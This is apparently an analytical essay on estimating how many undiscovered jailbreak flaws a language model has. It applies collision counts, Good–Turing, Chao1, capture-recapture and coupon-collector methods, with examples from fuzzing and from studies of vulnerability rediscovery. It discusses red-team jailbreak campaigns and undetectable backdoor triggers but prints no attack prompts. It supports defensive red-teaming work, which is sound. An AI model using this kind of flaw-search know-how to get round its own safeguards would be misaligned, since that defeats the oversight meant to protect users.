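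Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used the same idea to measure the variety of pictures image generators can produce. They generated a batch of faces, had a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checked those by eye for duplicates. For two of the generators, a batch of about 400 faces had at least a 50% chance of containing a duplicate. Arora and Zhang squared the batch size to get a rough limit of 160,000 different faces, fewer than the roughly 200,000 pictures in the training set. The more exact formula for even odds gives about 115,000. A third generator needed batches of 1,000, which suggests up to a million faces.

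### Common flaws hide rare ones

Flaws are unlikely to be equally easy to find. Let q_i be the share of successes that exploit flaw i. Two successes match with probability

q_1² + q_2² + … + q_M²,

which is 1/M if all the shares are equal and larger otherwise. Matches therefore come sooner, and the estimate falls below the true number of flaws.

The estimate can be far too low. Suppose a model has 1,000 flaws, where ten common ones account for 90% of successes and the other 990 share the remaining 10%. Two successes come from the same flaw about 8.1% of the time, so the estimate is only 12 flaws. After 40 successes, the team will typically have found 14 different flaws, which is already more than the estimate.

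Cryptographers have the same problem when a hash function produces some outputs more often than others. Bellare and Kohno (2004), in *Hash Function Balance and its Impact on Birthday Attacks*, define a function's balance as

μ = log_r(1/(q_1² + q_2² + … + q_r²)),

where r is the number of possible outputs and q_i is now the share of inputs that produce output i. The balance is 1 if every output is equally common and 0 if every input gives the same output. They prove that the expected number of evaluations before a collision is r^(μ/2), up to a constant factor. With a balance of 1, this is the usual square root. With a balance of 1/2, it is only r^(1/4), so a 128-bit function would have a collision after roughly 2^32 evaluations instead of 2^64.

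This lets an attacker find a hash collision sooner, and it can mislead a red team into taking early matches as a sign that few jailbreaks remain. Arora and Zhang give the example of a generator that produces one picture 10% of the time and otherwise draws from a huge number of others. A batch of 20 has a 61% chance of containing that picture at least twice.

### The chance that the next jailbreak is new

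A red team can avoid some of this problem by estimating the chance that its next success will exploit a new flaw, instead of the total number of flaws. The Good–Turing estimate of that chance is the number of flaws found exactly once divided by the number of successes. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, after working with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park (*Besting Good–Turing*, 2025).

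To see why it works, consider a flaw with share q. The chance that s successes all miss it and the next one finds it is q(1 − q)^s. The chance that exactly one of s successes finds it is sq(1 − q)^(s − 1), and dividing by s leaves q(1 − q)^(s − 1). The two expressions differ only by a factor of 1 − q, which is close to 1 for a rare flaw. Summing each expression over all flaws gives nearly the same total, whatever the shares are.

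If 40 successes include six flaws found twice and 28 found once, the estimated chance that the next success is a new flaw is 28/40, or 70%. At p = 0.001, the team should expect a new flaw about once every 1,400 attempts. In the example with 1,000 unequal flaws, an average of 4.9 flaws appear exactly once in 40 successes, which gives an estimate of 12%, equal to the true chance. The match-based estimate for the same model was wrong by a factor of about 80.

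But a single Good–Turing estimate can be far off by chance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound on the error that holds for any set of shares. With 95% confidence, the error is below about 16 percentage points for 1,000 successes and 83 points for 40. Typical errors are much smaller than these worst-case limits, but a team with only a few dozen successes shouldn't treat the estimate as precise.

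A 12% chance of something new could come from a handful of moderately rare flaws or from a thousand very rare ones. To get a minimum for the total, ecologists often use the Chao1 estimate, which they developed for counting species:

total ≈ D + ((s − 1)/s) × f_1²/(2f_2).

Here D is the number of different flaws found so far, f_1 is the number found once, and f_2 is the number found twice. For typical results from the example (14 different flaws, five found once and two found twice), the formula gives about 20 flaws, far below 1,000. No formula can recover the true total from 40 successes, because hundreds of the rare flaws could be absent without noticeably changing the results.

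### What fuzzing adds

Software testers have used these methods on far larger samples in fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find any that make it fail. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as an animal caught in a survey and each route through the program's code as a species.

In one example, the fuzzer AFL tested an image-processing program. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found 4,944 routes through the program, 447 of them only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would take a new route was therefore 447 in 63.6 million, or about 7 × 10^−6. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to about 8 × 10^−7.

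The program never crashed, so Good–Turing could not have given a useful estimate from crashes alone. But an input that causes a new kind of crash also takes a new route by Böhme's definition, so the chance of a new route is an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of crash. A red team with no successes would need something similar to count, such as different kinds of partial answer. It would also need a good reason to think that any jailbreak would first appear as a new kind of answer.

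Estimates of the total number of routes were less steady. Just before the sixth hour, the count seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000, but then it suddenly rose. The Chao1 estimate of the total was about 6,400 at 12 hours. After a week, the estimate had dropped to 5,408, and AFL had found 5,392 routes.

The sudden rise came from how AFL searches. It keeps inputs that reach new code and modifies them further, so one discovery can make many others more likely. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found that the usual estimates substantially understate the remaining risk in such a search. A tester who relies on them may stop a campaign that would need to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

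Researchers haven't settled how to correct for this. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test one proposed rule, waiting until the number of items seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. They will compare guided fuzzers with random ones and use artificial programs for which they know the right answer.

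Guided jailbreak searches raise the same difficulty. An attacker who keeps reusing a successful trick will produce many matches, which makes it look as if few flaws remain, while one who deliberately avoids old tricks will produce hardly any, even if little is left to find. Patching also reduces matches, since nobody can find a flaw again once it is fixed.

### Two teams and the overlap between them

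Ecologists also estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This is capture-recapture, and two red teams can use it by comparing their lists of flaws. If the first team finds a flaws, the second finds b, and m are on both lists, then the second team has found a share m/a of the first team's flaws. If it has found the same share of all flaws, the total is

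M ≈ ab/m.

If one team lists 30 flaws, the other lists 20, and six are on both lists, the estimated total is 100. Together the teams have found 44, so an estimated 56 remain unfound.

The estimated number still unfound depends heavily on how much the searches overlap. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared two Google tools on the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Over six months, BigSleep, which uses a language model, found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37, with a 25% overlap. If the 25% is a share of all distinct vulnerabilities found, the tools had about 16 in common. Capture-recapture then gives a total of about 100, with roughly 36 still unfound.

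Groß warns that this kind of comparison tends to underestimate overlap. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, the overlap was about 60%. At that overlap, 45 and 37 findings would imply a total of only 54, with about three unfound.

The formula also assumes that finding a flaw with one method makes it neither more nor less likely that the other method will find it. If some flaws are easy for both methods to find, the overlap is large and the estimate is too low. If each method finds flaws that the other can't, the overlap is small and the estimate may be too high. Groß concludes that a substantial part of the flaws could be found by only one of the two methods.

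AI models also seem to differ in which vulnerabilities they find. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports a test by the security company Echo in which three models searched the same three open-source projects. They produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential issues. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two, and one by all three. A version of Chao1 that treats each model as one sample estimates a total of about 290 potential issues, including those not yet found.

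But some of the 121 may not be real vulnerabilities. Two searchers seldom make the same mistake, so a false alarm looks like a rare flaw and inflates this kind of estimate. A red team's judge can cause the same error by flagging harmless completions as harmful.

### When searchers share methods

Shared methods usually make the estimate too low. Suppose there are 100 flaws, and two teams both run a published tool that finds the same ten. They search for the remaining 90 independently, and one team finds 20 while the other finds ten. On average, about 12 flaws end up on both lists. From their lists of 30 and 20, the teams would estimate a total of 49, less than half the true number.

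This kind of sharing is common. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, links duplicate reports about curl, a widely used program for transferring data, to several people running the same tools. Red teams also read the same papers and try the same well-known jailbreaks. They can reduce the problem by recording which method produced each success and leaving out successes that came from a shared tool. Successes that one team developed from the same prompt should also count only once.

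Whether to count such matches depends on the question. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied how often different people report the same software vulnerability. They counted cases where both used the same tool, because they wanted to know how likely a criminal was to find a vulnerability that a government was keeping secret, and a criminal can use a public tool too. Of the more than 2,600 serious vulnerabilities in their data, 12.7% were reported by at least two separate parties. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

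An earlier version of their analysis gave higher rates for the two browsers. It relied on the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's database, but many of those came from Google's own automated testing or from one person reporting the same bug twice. They corrected this by checking the labelled cases by hand.

Rediscovery rates also depend on how long people have to look. Herr and colleagues could count a second report only if it arrived before the vulnerability became public, since people have little reason to report one that is already public. The RAND Corporation studied a private collection of vulnerabilities that their vendors didn't know about. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the chance that somebody else would find one was under 1% in 90 days and 5.7% in a year, but 40% of the vulnerabilities became public over the lifetime of the collection. A low rediscovery rate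 can therefore mean that there are many vulnerabilities or that few people have searched for long.

### The cost of finding every flaw

Estimating the number of flaws takes far less work than finding them all. Mathematicians call the second task the coupon collector's problem, after someone who needs a complete set of coupons and gets a random one each time. If k of M equally likely flaws are still missing, each success finds a new one with probability k/M, so the next new flaw takes M/k successes on average. Adding these up from k = M down to k = 1 gives

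M × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M) ≈ M × (ln M + 0.58).

Finding every flaw takes about 710 successes if there are 130 flaws, and about 98,000 if there are 10,000. At p = 0.001, 98,000 successes take about 98 million attempts, compared with 125,000 attempts for the first repeat. The last missing flaw of the 10,000 alone takes an average of 10,000 successes.

Rare flaws make a complete search much longer. If 1,000 flaws were equally likely, finding all of them would take about 7,500 successes. In the earlier example, where ten common flaws account for 90% of successes, it would take about 74,000. All these figures cover only flaws the red team's methods can reach. A backdoor with a secret cryptographic trigger would never produce a success, so it would not affect the estimates.

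### When are two jailbreaks the same?

Nobody seems to have published a match-based, Good–Turing or capture-recapture estimate for jailbreaks found by a red team, at least in 2025 or 2026. The nearest work counts the types of failure found without estimating how many are missing. *ProbeLLM* (2026) groups language models' errors into clusters and finds that models with higher error rates have more clusters (correlation 0.86), which it interprets as a sign that their failures are more varied. But a larger sample of errors will usually contain more clusters even if the total number of types is the same, so the correlation could partly reflect sample size.

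*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that the number of known failure types in a given area of use grows only with the logarithm of the number of failures observed. Going from 100 failures to 10,000 would add no more types than going from one to 100. The paper acknowledges that this still needs to be tested by counting the types in samples of different sizes.

Red teams already have data they could use. Anthropic received 113 jailbreak reports in the first campaign described in *Constitutional Classifiers*. These reports form 6,328 pairs, so even if there were 2,000 equally likely flaws, about three pairs should share a flaw. But someone would first have to decide which reports describe the same flaw.

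That decision can change the answer more than any choice of formula. Take the 40 successes again, with three different standards for a match:

| Two successes match if they have | Matching pairs | Estimated flaws |
|---|---|---|
| The same exact prompt | 0 | probably over 260 |
| The same specific trick | 6 | 130 |
| The same broad strategy | 78 | 10 |

The match counts are invented, but any of the three standards could be reasonable. The same question arises for the 63 random recipes that were universal on Grok 4.5 in FAR.AI's test, since many may have worked because of one shared ingredient.

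Software developers can often treat two bug reports as the same flaw if one code change fixes both. They could try something similar with a language model by patching it against one jailbreak and checking whether the other still works, but the result depends on the patch. A filter that blocks a single phrase may leave a close variant working, while heavier safety training may stop jailbreaks that have little in common.

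Human judgement is not very reliable either. Böhme cites a study in which even expert taxonomists were right only 60% of the time about whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee.

Small errors in matching matter because 40 successes form 780 pairs. If reviewers wrongly match 1% of the pairs that are really different, they will produce about eight false matches. Added to six real matches, these lower the estimate from 130 flaws to about 57. Collecting more successes doesn't help, because the false matches grow at the same rate as the pairs. At a 1% error rate, the estimate will settle below 100 even if the model has a million flaws.
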